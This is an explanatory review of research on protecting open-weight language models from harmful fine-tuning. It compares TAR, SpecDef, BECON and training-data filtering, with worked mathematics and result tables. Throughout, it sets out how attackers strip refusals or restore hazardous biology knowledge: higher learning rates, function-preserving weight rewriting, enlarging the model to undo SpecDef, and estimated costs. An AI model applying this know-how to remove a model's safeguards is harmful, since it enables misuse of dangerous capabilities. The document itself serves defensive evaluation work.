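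One of the two was Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that the step has little effect. With the better settings, it reduced the StrongREJECT score after weakened fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. After full-strength fine-tuning, the score was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

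Fine-tuning on harmless data is a more direct test of accidental damage to a model's safety training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.35. A defence called CRL lowered it to 0.26 with almost no loss of general ability. Under deliberate attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

A defence like this can still help careless users. Qi and colleagues regard protection against harmless modifications as real progress, as long as nobody presents it as protection against attackers.

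There is still little evidence for this benefit. Many ordinary fine-tuning runs last longer than 64 steps, and the results varied greatly between models. Some defences may even be poorly suited to preventing accidents. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and a company that fine-tuned a TAR model on data containing a little hazardous text could end up with a broken product. A developer who wants to prevent accidents should choose a defence by testing it on harmless and slightly contaminated data, because results against deliberate attacks don't reliably predict how it will perform on such data.

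### Why designers and outsiders get different results

A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best methods withstood several hundred when other researchers tested them.

Part of the explanation is that a designer has to finish the defence before release, while the attacker chooses a method afterwards. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and found that each relies on limited assumptions about the attack, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

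They tested this by training for longer. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to four models, and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data at three learning rates. In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT. On one model, at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's score. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one of the models throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability.

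Designers also test a defence against known attacks and improve it until it withstands them. Tamirisa and colleagues describe doing this with TAR. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions, restoring biosecurity scores to 58.7% on average. After they added a short version of that attack to the training, the average fell to 29.7%. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but results against that attack no longer show how well the defence handles new ones, and an outsider can try attacks that nobody used in training.

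Researchers also disagree about how to count a collapse in general ability. For Tamirisa and colleagues, a model that becomes useless under attack has defended itself. TamperBench agrees in effect, because it discards attacks that cost the model too much ability. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, count the same collapse against the defence. They measured models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning and multiplied two numbers at each point:

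score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Adding up the scores over the whole run gives more credit to protection that lasts longer, even if it eventually fails. TAR came last of 11 models, with an overall score of 0.145, while an undefended Llama model of similar size scored 0.316.

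TAR scored very high on safety in this test, at 0.917, but only 0.144 on capability. The safety score means that the model answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. This is well below the level of guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The collapse counts as a success against an attacker, who has obtained nothing of value, but a customer who caused it by accident would have lost a working model. The test used only 100 questions from each benchmark, so small differences between the other models mean little.

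Outside tests can be unfair too, if they use attacks that the designer never claimed to resist. Qi and colleagues avoided this by using only the kinds of fine-tuning each defence was meant to withstand. They recommend that designers state those limits as clearly as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so its buyer knows not to leave it unguarded for long. An equivalent rating for TAR would have to list the fine-tuning methods it covers, give a limit of about 500 steps, and report both the average and worst results from repeated attempts.

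## Making released weights slow to train

TAR and the other defences tested so far came without a proof that they slow an attacker down. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues used the mathematics of gradient descent to work out what makes training slow, and built a defence called SpecDef on that basis. The limit they found on such defences also applies to SpecDef.

### Curvature limits the learning rate

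How large a learning rate can be depends on how sharply the loss curves. Write ℓ for the loss, so that L can stand for its curvature, and take a model with one weight:

ℓ(θ) = ½Lθ²

The loss is lowest at θ = 0 and its gradient is Lθ. One training step gives

θ ← θ − ηLθ = (1 − ηL)θ

so every step multiplies θ by 1 − ηL. Training makes progress only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means

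0 < η < 2/L

The best learning rate is 1/L, which takes θ to 0 in one step. Between 1/L and 2/L, θ jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it, and above 2/L each jump is longer than the last. The earlier loss (θ − 3)² has a curvature of 2, so its limit of 2/L is 1, which is why training alternated between two values at a rate of 1 and diverged at 1.1.

Sharp curvature does not slow this model down, because the holder can simply set η to 1/L. The difficulty arises when one learning rate has to suit two weights:

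ℓ(u, v) = ½(10,000u² + v²)

The curvature in u is 10,000, so the learning rate must stay below 0.0002. At a rate of 0.0001, u reaches its minimum in one step, but v shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes 23,025 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. If v were the only weight, a rate of 1 would bring it to its minimum in one step.

A large model's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and it limits how high the learning rate can be.

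Rounding also sets a lower limit on the learning rate. If a program keeps three significant digits, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1.00 gives 1.001, which rounds back to 1.00. Rosati and colleagues observed that many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth. If a developer could make the loss so sharp that 2/L fell below that limit, no learning rate would work, because any rate high enough to change the weights would also wreck the model.

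### How the number of steps grows

Textbook results on gradient descent give the number of steps that is enough to reach a solution. Let D be the distance between the released weights and the solution. For plain gradient descent on a smooth loss,

(LD/ε)² steps

are enough to bring the size of the gradient down to ε. If the loss is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, a faster method devised by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in

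√(2LD²/ε) − 1 steps

No method that uses only gradients has a better worst case. Making the curvature 100 times sharper multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

A developer might also try to increase D by moving the weights further from a solution, but fine-tuning starts close to a solution for most tasks, and Rosati and colleagues report that earlier attempts were ineffective. Another idea is to trap training in a poor local minimum, a dip from which every small step leads uphill. Such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find, and some randomness in the steps can get training out of them. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

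These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but training may need far fewer, which is a weakness if a defence is based on them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection to defences that rely on the condition number, the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest. In the example with u and v, that ratio is 10,000. But if training starts at v = 0, only u has to change, and one step at a learning rate of 0.0001 is enough. Sharp curvature slows training only if the weights also have to change in the flatter directions.

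### The same function with different weights

Function-preserving rewriting changes a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but its response to further training changes. Simply making the weights larger to sharpen the loss would change the model's outputs.

Take the model f(x) = abx, with the target 1 at x = 1, and train only a. The loss is ½(ab − 1)² and its gradient in a is b(ab − 1). From a = 0 and b = 1, one step at a rate of 1 gives

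a ← 0 − 1 × 1 × (0 − 1) = 1

and the model is exactly right. Now start from a = 0 and b = 0.1. The model still outputs 0 for every x, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them. But the first step moves a only to 0.1, which makes the output 0.01. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − b², or 0.99, and reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 takes 230 steps.

The holder can get the speed back by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. The first step then gives a = 100 × 0.1 = 10, so ab = 1 and training is finished.

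A larger b causes the opposite problem. At b = 10 the curvature is 100, and a rate of 1 multiplies the error by −99 at every step. Lowering the rate to 0.01 again gives the answer in one step. When every trained weight changes speed by the same factor, a new learning rate cancels the effect exactly. Rosati and colleagues proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance* for a small trainable layer on top of a fixed language model. Scaling the layer by s and training at a rate of η is the same as training the original at ηs². In the earlier example s is 0.1, so the rate had to rise by a factor of 100.

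With many weights, a rewriting can speed up some directions and slow down others. If it multiplies the list of weights by an invertible matrix A, then plain gradient descent on the new version has the same effect as this rule on the original:

θ ← θ − ηP∇ℓ(θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

The matrix P gives each direction a different learning rate, and in general no choice of η can cancel that.

Developers and attackers can both change how fast a model trains by rewriting its weights without changing its outputs. In one pair of runs in the October paper, two versions of an unlearned BERT-Tiny model gave identical outputs, but one took 280 steps to recover the lost ability and the other took 25. The paper found a similar effect in models trained on filtered data. So a guaranteed minimum recovery time based only on properties that rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs, can't exceed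 the recovery time of the fastest version a holder of the weights can reach. For f(x) = abx with a = 0, the fastest version needs one step, so the guaranteed minimum can't exceed one step.

### How SpecDef works

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, modifies a finished model to make one part of it extremely sensitive to change. The developer chooses a few weight matrices, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a number α, and inserts a second matrix beside each one to reverse the scaling, so that the pair does what the original matrix did.

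A model with three weights shows why this could slow training:

f(x, y) = bcx + dy

Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the product bc from 1 to 1.1 and d from 0 to 1. If b and c both start at 1, a learning rate of 0.5 brings bc close to its target almost at once and halves the error in d with every step.

SpecDef with α = 100 would turn b into 100 and c into 0.01. Their product is still 1, but a small change in c has 100 times as much effect on it. At the old rate of 0.5, the first step moves c from 0.01 to 5.01 and the product from 1 to about 501. A rate of 0.0001 is safe for c, but then d takes 23,025 steps to get within a tenth of its target, as v did in the earlier example.

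In a real network, the developer needs to know that stretching a weight matrix will sharpen the loss. Rosati and colleagues proved a lower bound for this. For networks whose Hessian contains a block of the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix that the developer can stretch,

sharpest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, which depend on the data and the rest of the network. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure the misalignment between the directions that neighbouring matrices stretch. If either angle is 90 degrees, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Otherwise, the developer can make the curvature as high as they like by increasing σ₁(B). In practice, some kinds of matrix worked much better than others, so a developer has to test the kind they choose.

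Unlike TAR, SpecDef involves no training. Treating 10 layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. Even when Rosati and colleagues multiplied the chosen singular values by as much as a billion, none of the model's scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by more than about one point. The small differences come from rounding.

WMDP scores did not change either. SpecDef removes no knowledge and adds no refusals, so users can still get anything they could get from the original model by asking or by using a jailbreak. It can only protect a safeguard that the developer has already added.

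### Fine-tuning at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, from which a method called ELM had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to restore the knowledge by training the model at five learning rates, three runs at each. A run ended when the model scored more than 60% on WMDP's biology questions, when it collapsed, or after 510 steps. They counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next word, so a doubling means it predicts text much less accurately.

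They put nine earlier safeguards that developers had trained into models through the same test. All nine passed 60% at the highest rate, and they did so within 66 steps on average. This table shows four of them:

| Model | WMDP at release | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 steps | 67.1% after 20 steps |
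| RMU, the method published with WMDP | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 65.0% after 33 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 61.8% after 66 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4% | Collapsed after 10 steps | Collapsed after 10 steps |

TAR held out for the whole run at the lowest rate, but its recovery time is at most 66 steps.

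With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run at every rate collapsed, and the collapsed models' WMDP scores stayed below chance. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as a successful defence, as TAR's designers do.

A multiplier of α = 1,000 was too small, since fine-tuning runs at the lowest learning rate still raised the average WMDP score to 42.4%. Protecting refusals in a Llama model that had not been through unlearning took an α of one million to make every harmful fine-tuning run collapse.

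A multiplier that is too small can speed up harmful fine-tuning. At the lowest rate, ordinary Llama took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of about 60%, but with α = 1,000 it took 33, because the larger gradients made each step more effective without causing a collapse. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, since at least one of those runs did damage the model and the grading program sometimes scored gibberish as harmful. The pattern was similar for gpt-oss-20b, which was fine-tuned with an adapter. At the lowest rate, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened the attack from 580 steps to 16. A multiplier of 10,000 made every run collapse.

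In the example with b, c and d, a holder might avoid the slowdown by giving each weight its own learning rate. Common training programs do something like this automatically, and Rosati and colleagues used one of them, AdamW, throughout. They also tried three methods that take account of curvature. The best of these, Muon, reached the WMDP target in 140 steps at α = 1,000, compared with 316 on the model without SpecDef, but every Muon run collapsed at α = 100,000.

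### Why the earlier safeguards gave way

None of the earlier safeguards relies on sharp curvature. Rosati and colleagues compared the singular values of the defended models' weight matrices with those of ordinary Llama and found hardly any difference. That isn't surprising, because the developers used standard training, which tends to keep these values moderate.

More likely, these methods make the loss flat in the directions that matter for the harmful task, as in the model with b = 0.1, where the gradient is small and each step achieves little. The holder of that model could raise the learning rate. In a large model, a higher rate may first cause a collapse in another, sharper direction, so flatness can resist fine-tuning for a while.

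To test this explanation, Rosati and colleagues applied a mild function-preserving rewriting to the defended models. The rewriting was far too weak to block training itself but should remove the flatness, and in most cases the protection disappeared. With RepNoise, the WMDP score had reached only 45.9% after 510 steps, but after the rewriting it reached 63% in about 26. With RMU, it went from 57.3% after 510 steps to 61.8% after about 23. TAR did better, with its average score rising from 30.2% to 51% and at least one run collapsing.

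This also means that two defences can work against each other. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone kept the share of harmful answers at 9.8% through 2,597 steps. With SpecDef (α = 1,000) added to the RepNoise developers' model, the share reached 70.5% in about 40 steps. TAR and SpecDef worked well together, though, and the pair needed a smaller multiplier than SpecDef alone.

### The limit theorem

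SpecDef resisted every standard fine-tuning method in these tests, but the testers did not first change the rewritten weights, as someone holding them could. Rosati and colleagues did not try to disguise what SpecDef does to a model, and they acknowledge that someone who recognises the change can reverse it. Because another developer might hide the change, they looked for a limit that would apply to all defences of this kind.

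The results assume a network that alternates between weight matrices and activation functions, which are simple fixed operations applied to each number. The activation functions and their first two derivatives must not amplify their inputs much. The data must have a maximum size, as the inputs to language and image models do. With further technical conditions, the results extend to the transformers used for language models.

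Under these assumptions, they proved that a developer who wants to make the loss arbitrarily sharp without changing the model's function must do so through the weight matrices, because no other part of the network can add unlimited curvature.

The second result gives the cost of undoing this. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. A holder who makes the model about k times as large, without changing its outputs, can reduce that value to

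M^(1/k)

The cost therefore grows in proportion to k, while the sharpness falls very quickly:

| Size of the holder's model | Largest singular value if M = 10⁶ | Largest singular value if M = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| 2 × | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 × | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 × | 10 | 100 |
| 12 × | about 3 | 10 |

If training works once the largest value is down to 10, the holder of the first model has to make the model 6 times as large. The developer can raise M from a million to a trillion just by choosing a larger α, and the holder then has to make the model 12 times as large. Squaring M only doubles k. Because the holder's work grows only with the logarithm of M, increasing M adds far less protection than lengthening an encryption key.

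The theorem gives an amount of resources that is sufficient, so a method that needs less may exist. Rosati and colleagues think such a method is unlikely for the class as a whole, and they found that two obvious shortcuts ruined the model.

The experiments broadly agree with the formula. When SpecDef had altered one layer of the unlearned Llama model, adding one layer was enough to undo a multiplier of 100,000, adding two undid a multiplier of a million, and adding three undid a multiplier of a billion. The model then passed 60% on WMDP after 130, 100 and 30 training steps, respectively. Training collapsed when fewer layers were added.

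Undoing SpecDef required enlarging the model more when the researchers applied it to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a model 4 times as large, a million took 6 times and ten million took 10 times. The researchers attribute this to moderate stretching in one layer multiplying the stretching in the next. Even the tenfold enlargement raised memory use only from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If 10 steps are again enough to remove the refusals, the attack takes 75 seconds instead of 27.

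The same factor would matter more for the largest open models. Enlarging a model with 120 billion weights tenfold would give it 1.2 trillion, and few people have hardware that can train a model of that size. Rosati and colleagues expect such costs to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants to develop weapons. Attackers with few resources can still use a modified copy that someone better equipped has published.

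Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing gradient descent cannot secure open weights. This conclusion is slightly broader than their theorem, which does not cover TAR, RepNoise and similar methods because they do not depend on large singular values. But those methods failed in practice even when the model was not enlarged, so they do not secure open weights either.

### Friction for careless users

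SpecDef would stop a company that innocently fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records. The company would notice this failure more easily than a loss of refusals. After about 10 steps, the model would be unable to write sensible text, so the company wouldn't deploy it to customers by mistake. Rosati and colleagues also suggest using such methods to stop a model from picking up unsafe behaviour when further training happens to reward that behaviour.

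SpecDef's drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, just as a final class blocks all subclasses. Customers who need to customise a model will choose another.

SpecDef could also harm people who never train the model. Many users quantize a downloaded model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller computer. Rosati and colleagues tried using quantization to get past SpecDef and found that it immediately made the model unstable. That defeats the attack, but it suggests that an honest user who quantizes the model just to run it on a laptop could also end up with a broken copy.

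SpecDef therefore has a narrow use. It could help a developer who wants to publish a model for use unchanged and is mainly worried about accidents. Such a developer should set the multiplier high and test it at many learning rates, because a weak version may speed up the loss of refusals it is meant to prevent.

### Slowing only harmful training

A more useful defence would make training slow on harmful data and leave it fast on everything else. BECON, the method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, attempts this by training the model with examples of harmful text. It combines flat and sharp directions. To create flatness, it simulates one small step of length ρ towards a lower harmful loss and penalizes the improvement, which for a small step is approximately

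ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ after the step) ≈ ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

Reducing this shrinks the harmful gradient. Other terms increase the ratio between the sharpest and flattest curvature of the harmful loss, so raising the learning rate is less likely to help.

Flatness contributed most of the protection. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems after replacing a fifth of the data with harmful examples, much as a careless or dishonest customer of a fine-tuning service might. The table gives the share of harmful answers afterwards:

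| Defence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 23.9% |
| With sharper curvature only | 20.1% |
| With flatness only | 10.4% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% |

The model also learned the mathematics slightly better with BECON than without it. In separate tests of harmless training on three tasks, a model with BECON roughly matched an undefended model on one, did better on another and scored about two points lower on the third. This is an advantage over SpecDef, though BECON lowered the score on one general test from 76.3% to 71.7%.

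BECON slows down an attacker who trains only on harmful data. After 5 passes through the data, 1.0% of the protected model's answers were harmful, compared with 13.0% for RepNoise and 42.6% for TAR. After 20 passes, RepNoise did better than BECON, and after 100, all three were between 52% and 56%. The ranking therefore depends on how long the attacker trains. According to the paper, BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and its protection may weaken when the harmful data differs from the examples used to build the defence.

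In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues pursued the same aim in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. A distribution here is a kind of data, such as harmful instructions. A finite-sample guarantee specifies how far a result from a limited number of examples carries over to the rest of the data they represent. Such a guarantee is useful because a developer can never collect every harmful text an attacker might use. Targeting only harmful data could also remove SpecDef's greatest drawback by leaving honest users free to train.

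However, it does not remove the limit. In October, Rosati and colleagues described the guarantees in this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions". A developer can reasonably assume that a careless company will use standard training on the weights as published, so such a guarantee could be useful against accidents. But a determined holder can rewrite the weights before training. If the defence works by sharpening the loss through the weight matrices, the holder can reduce that sharpness with the effort the theorem gives, whichever data the developer had in mind.

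## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

The defences described so far are meant to hide hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned, or to make it hard to bring back. A developer can instead remove the hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The holder then has to supply the knowledge, rather than just use fine-tuning to uncover what is still in the weights.

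In Java, a subclass can't inherit a method that nobody wrote, but the subclass's author can write it. How much work that takes depends on what the class already contains. The graphics library's Sketch class has a method, `penDistance`, that returns the total length of the lines in a drawing. If Sketch has no method for estimating how long the drawing takes, a programmer can add one in a single line:

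```java
class TimedSketch extends Sketch {
    double drawingTime(double speed) { return penDistance() / speed; }
}
```

Sketch also has no method that names the object in the drawing. Writing one could take months, far more work than adding the other missing method. For filtered training data, the relevant measure is how much work it would take to teach the model what its developer left out.

### Filtering the training data

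To measure this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model saw unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats, using a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
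2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The developer removes those above a threshold.

The first stage, a simple text search, cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. Only the other 8.42% went on to the second stage, so that stage took about 0.83% as much computation as training. A leaflet telling people to cover their coughs might mention pathogens often enough to reach the second stage, where it would pass.

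The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed the whole 8.42%, including many harmless documents about biology. Even so, tests of general ability showed no clear loss. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to revise WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, far above chance. They made two harder versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other shows the model one answer at a time and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

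### Signs that the knowledge is absent

Harmless fine-tuning can help distinguish absent knowledge from hidden knowledge, which a low score alone can't do. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on general text unrelated to biology. They did the same with models that had been through circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. The circuit-breaking models soon answered hazardous questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. RepNoise and TAR had also lost much of their effect after training on unrelated data.

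This makes filtering a good safeguard against accidents. A company can fine-tune a filtered model on its customer-service records without bringing back hazardous knowledge, because the model never learned any. Unlike SpecDef, filtering still lets the company train the model.

To test what a determined holder of the weights could do, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In an online summary, O'Brien wrote that the filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. The researchers say this resistance is more than ten times that of safeguards added after pretraining.

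However, the models were not very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions. A stronger model might learn more from the same amount of text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models that learn more efficiently need more extensive filtering.

### Recovery in 126 steps

The strongly filtered model was much less resistant to further training in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, where Rosati and colleagues tested it alongside TAR, RepNoise and other safeguards. At the highest learning rate, it passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions after an average of 126 steps. At the next lower rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended at 510 steps.

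At the highest rate, the longest any of the earlier safeguards lasted was still 126 steps, but TAR lasted 66, so the advantage was about twofold. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the other safeguards protected a more capable Llama model, which may learn faster.

The figures of 126 and 10,000 steps don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* |
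|---|---|---|
| Test | Versions of WMDP that make shortcuts harder | Standard WMDP questions |
| Comparison | Score of the unfiltered model | A fixed score of 60% |
| Filtered model's score at release | About chance on the harder version | 40.8% |
| Result | Still below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps | Passed 60% after 126 steps |

A model's score on the standard questions can rise without the model learning any hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the models more resistant, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect the text made them better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

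That may explain part of the quick recovery, but probably not all of it. The unfiltered model scored about 50% at release, so the filtered one overtook it on the standard test. A developer who relied on the 10,000-step figure would overestimate the protection against someone who used the higher learning rate and settled for a score of 60%.

### Rewriting the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the earlier result more directly. They applied function-preserving rewriting to the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. The rewriting took one pass over some of the weights and needed no training data. They then trained each version for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, holding back 100 questions to test whether the model had learned anything beyond those it was trained on.

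| Model | Practised questions | Held-back questions | Steps to reach 60% on practised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The scores are averages of three runs, and the step counts are medians. Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the practised questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it slower than the filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had learned from all the hazardous documents.

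Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model. Their experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion, because it covers only one pair of models, one budget of 293 steps and three runs of each version. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. Training on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions is also very different from training on 300 million tokens of scientific text.

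On the 100 held-back questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With so few questions, chance alone can shift a score by about 5 points, so this result can't establish whether the gap closed, and filtering may still have some benefit.

The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. If rewriting would also have sped up the unfiltered model, the filtered one might still have been slower. By their own reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model that a holder can reach.

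O'Brien and colleagues had apparently not replied publicly by early December 2026. The experiment shows a gap in the original tests, which measured only the models as released. A developer who reports a recovery time for a filtered model should also measure it after rewriting.

### No information, but recovery in one step

The October paper's mathematical result doesn't depend on these models. It concerns whether removing information can guarantee slow recovery. The paper measures information by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

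I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here Y is the right answer, Z is the model's output, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that TAR also uses. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once the output is known.

A model with one weight computes f(x) = ax. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0. An observer's uncertainty about the answer is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, both before and after seeing the output, so the mutual information between the output and the answer is zero, and no method could extract the answer from this output.

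The holder's loss is ½(ax − x)². Because x² is always 1, this equals ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives

a ← 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the model is right every time.

To apply this to filtered data, Rosati and colleagues add a second weight, v, for an unrelated useful task. The developer trains only v, using only harmless data, and leaves a at 0, so the released weights contain no information about the harmful data either. The holder's step changes a and leaves v alone, so the useful ability survives. A guarantee based only on how little information a model contains must cover this case too, so it can never ensure that the holder needs more than one step.

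Recovery is so quick because the input already provides everything the task needs, as `penDistance` does for the missing `drawingTime` method. Not every model with no information recovers this quickly. The model f(x) = abx also outputs 0 whether the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1 or with both weights at 0. One step of gradient descent is enough in the first case, but in the second both gradients are zero, so the weights never change unless a holder restarts training by changing one by hand.

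Information can also remain in the weights without making recovery much faster. Suppose a model's single weight θ starts at 0, and the right answer Y is either 1 or −1. The model trains once on the right answer and then 50 times on harmless examples whose answer is 0, always at a learning rate of 0.1. The first step moves θ to 0.1Y, and each later step multiplies it by 0.9, which leaves

θ = 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ × Y ≈ 0.0005Y

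The model's output is now almost zero, but its sign still gives the answer exactly. A holder who fine-tunes this model at the same rate until the loss ½(θ − Y)² is at most 0.05 needs 11 steps, the same number as for a model never trained on the answer.

Hidden and absent knowledge are therefore different, but that difference alone doesn't determine how long recovery takes. Real language models are much more complicated than these examples, and the proof gives no reason to think that a filtered model would recover in one step. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attacker down, but argue that a guarantee also needs assumptions about how the attacker trains. A model that knows a lot of ordinary biology may already have much of what it needs to learn the hazardous parts.

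### How much text a holder needs

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much training it takes to add knowledge that a model lacks. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a hazardous subject and trained models of four sizes on text from which they had removed most medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

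They also tested a second defence, which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and c sets the strength of the suppression.

| Number of weights | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
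|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

With filtering alone, the largest model caught up after training on about a novel's worth of text. Suppression raised that about twentyfold, to two million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Suppression had little effect on the model's ability to predict general text, but it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

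These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because predicting medical text is easier than answering questions about particular facts. A model can get better at prediction by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. At the end of fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, even though it had long since caught up at predicting medical text.

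Filtering a subject out of training data can leave a model with little knowledge of it but still able to learn it quickly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which slowed their largest models' learning about medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computation. But when Glarou and Jaggi applied token filtering to their largest model, it caught up after 230,000 tokens of medical text, only about twice as many as with document filtering. The results probably differ because filtered pretraining data contains very little medicine, whereas a holder who fine-tunes the model uses only medical text.

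### What fine-tuning costs

Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars for thousands of steps suggests that the computing is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost for *Deep Ignorance*, whose four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors. A single run that retrains all the weights needs nearly 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour.

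Maiwald and colleagues say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That slightly overstates the result, because the $50 attempt by O'Brien and colleagues ended with the filtered models still behind the unfiltered one. But even if full recovery took ten times as long, it would cost only about $500.

The developer's filter takes much less computation than pretraining but more than the holder's fine-tuning. One fine-tuning run processed about 1/1,800 as much text as pretraining, so it took roughly 0.06% of the computation. The filter's second stage took 0.83% of pretraining's computation, about 15 times as much as the fine-tuning run.

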